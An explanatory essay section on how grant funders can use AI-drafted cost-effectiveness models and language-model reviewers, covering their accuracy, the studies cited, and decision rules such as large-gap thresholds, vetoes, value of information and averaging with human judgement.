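An inaccurate model can be worse than no model if the funder trusts it too much. In the earlier calculation, where 90% of estimates were within a factor of ten of the truth, modelling a typical $100,000 application gained about $1,000. Suppose 90% of estimates from AI-drafted models are only within a factor of 100. A funder that corrects for this gains about $30 per application. A funder that still corrects as if the estimates were within a factor of ten approves about 15% of applications instead of 3%, and loses nearly $5,000 per application compared with rejecting them all.

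Most of the cost of using a model comes from checking it. A reviewer who spends two hours checking the structure, the sources and the three or four most important inputs adds $200 to a draft that cost 35 cents to generate.

### AI reviewers in grant rounds

Some funders have begun to use AI to assess applications. La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, has a language model score proposals and sends the lowest-scoring ones to two experts for a quick look. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), the foundation rejects a proposal without a full review only if the model gives it a low score and both experts judge it weak.

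An individual donor went much further, giving Google's Gemini the criteria and applications for about $5,700 of AI credits and letting it pick the winners (*I did my first ever grant last month*, 2026). The donor believed this was less biased than choosing personally, but also felt it was unfair not to have read every application.

AI safety funders seem more cautious. The announcement *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* names three human reviewers and mentions no AI reviewer.

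Tests on government grants give some idea of what AI reviewers miss. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on six real British engineering and computing proposals with planted flaws, such as inflated budgets, impossible timelines and missing expertise. It compared three set-ups: one reading of the whole proposal, a separate review of each section, and a "council" of five AI personas that ranked each other's reviews.

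Of the three AI systems, the one that reviewed proposals section by section worked best. The council used much more computing but did no better than a single reading. All three readily noticed when a proposal didn't fit the funding call, but they mostly missed flaws in clarity. Experienced reviewers found the AI feedback largely valid but too focused on compliance. For a speculative grant, compliance matters much less than whether the idea could work.

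A funder can use a model's scores to rank proposals, but not with a threshold designed for human scores. In one of the funding calls that Thelwall and colleagues studied, human reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 out of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.82. The best model's scores averaged 4.70, with a standard deviation of only 0.29. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off of 4 would pass about two-thirds of proposals on the human scores and about 99% on the model's.

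The model's ranking was also much less like the funding panel's. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.14 with those of individual panel members, whose scores had a correlation of 0.38 with each other. The model saw only two sections of each proposal. The funder required models that could run offline, to protect confidentiality, and the researchers left out the largest of these because they need expensive equipment. A leading model given the full application might do considerably better.

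Agreement with experts would still not prove that the reasoning was sound. *SAGE* (2026) points out that a plausible score may rest on an arithmetic error or on evidence that belongs to a different criterion. Its system breaks a review into 228 small judgements, each tied to evidence in the application, so that a person can correct one without redoing the rest. This makes checking easier, but staff with three hours per application can't check all 228, so they would have to choose the ones most likely to change the decision.

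### Four rules for using the result

A funder that knew how noisy its estimates were could correct each one and follow the result. Most funders don't know this, so they need a simpler rule.

**Acting only on large differences** means that staff ignore a gap between two estimates unless it exceeds a set factor, such as three. The right factor depends on how much of the error the two estimates share. The table gives the chance that the project with the higher estimate is really better, using the assumptions from the start of this section. For similar projects, the added assumption is that using the same figure for risk removed halves the noise.

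| Gap between the estimates | Unrelated projects | Similar projects |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 63% | 82% |
| Factor of 10 | 75% | 97% |
| Factor of 100 | 91% | Over 99% |

A threefold gap is good evidence when a funder compares two interpretability projects, for example, but weak evidence when it compares an interpretability project with a political campaign. The rule also wastes information if the funder has to choose between the two and has no other reason to prefer either, since a 63% chance of being right is better than a coin toss.

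People may be better at ranking projects than at estimating their dollar value. In *Austin's Scores*, Austin valued a set of forecasting projects in dollars. He could imagine changing any figure by a factor of two in either direction, but was somewhat more confident in the order. He also felt that the money and time spent on a project had influenced his estimate of its value. If that happens often, expensive projects will look more valuable than they are, and estimates will understate the real differences in value per dollar.

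**The funder can use the model as a veto**, rejecting any application with a very low estimate but never approving one because its estimate is high. This protects the funder from the optimizer's curse, since an inflated estimate is never enough to get a grant approved. On the same assumptions, a typical application with an estimate at a tenth of the bar has only about a 2% chance of truly meeting the bar, so the funder would lose few good grants.

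The veto fails when the model leaves out the main benefit. A formula that counts only adopted techniques would reject a project whose main value lay in training its staff. *La Caixa*'s requirement that two people also find the proposal weak is a sensible safeguard against this. A funder that uses its model only as a veto also gets no help finding the rare grant that is ten times better than the bar.

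**The model is useful for choosing what to investigate.** Suppose staff intend to approve the invented AI safety grant but realise that its chance of adoption, which they put at 25%, is equally likely to be 10% or 40%. Five hours of interviews with AI developers would cost $500 and, in this simple case, reveal which is right. At 40%, the grant passes easily. At 10%, its expected effect is 0.24 microdooms, below the 0.4 it needs, and the funder would spend the money at the bar instead. The interviews therefore gain an average of 0.08 microdooms, worth $20,000 at the bar.

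This rule is the least demanding, because the model only has to identify a question worth answering. It fails when nobody can investigate the deciding input, as often happens with the figure for risk removed. It can also hide mistakes if staff investigate only the applications with high estimates, because they will never find out which of the others the model undervalued.

**Averaging the model's estimate with a grantmaker's judgement score** should be more accurate than using either alone if the two make different mistakes. The choice of average can change the decision. Suppose the model's estimate for the invented grant is 0.6 microdooms and an experienced grantmaker's overall guess is 0.2. The arithmetic mean is 0.4, exactly at the bar. The geometric mean, which suits errors of this kind, is about 0.35, so the grant falls below the bar.

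Equal weights make sense only if both sources are equally reliable. If the grantmaker is typically off by a factor of three and the model by a factor of ten, and their errors are independent, the grantmaker's guess should get about four-fifths of the weight. The combined estimate is then about 0.25 microdooms.

A funder that scores applications from -5 to +5, as the Long-Term Future Fund did, can't average those scores with microdooms directly. It could turn both into rankings, but a project ten times as good as the next would then count as only one place better.

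Averaging also loses much of its benefit if one source has influenced the other. Reviewers on grantmaking.ai could see each other's private scores. The team had considered hiding them, and a commenter suggested collecting first impressions privately and comparing them with people's views after discussion. A funder that averages a model with judgement similarly needs to collect the grantmaker's estimate before showing them the model's, because a grantmaker who has already seen "0.6 microdooms" is unlikely to guess 0.2.
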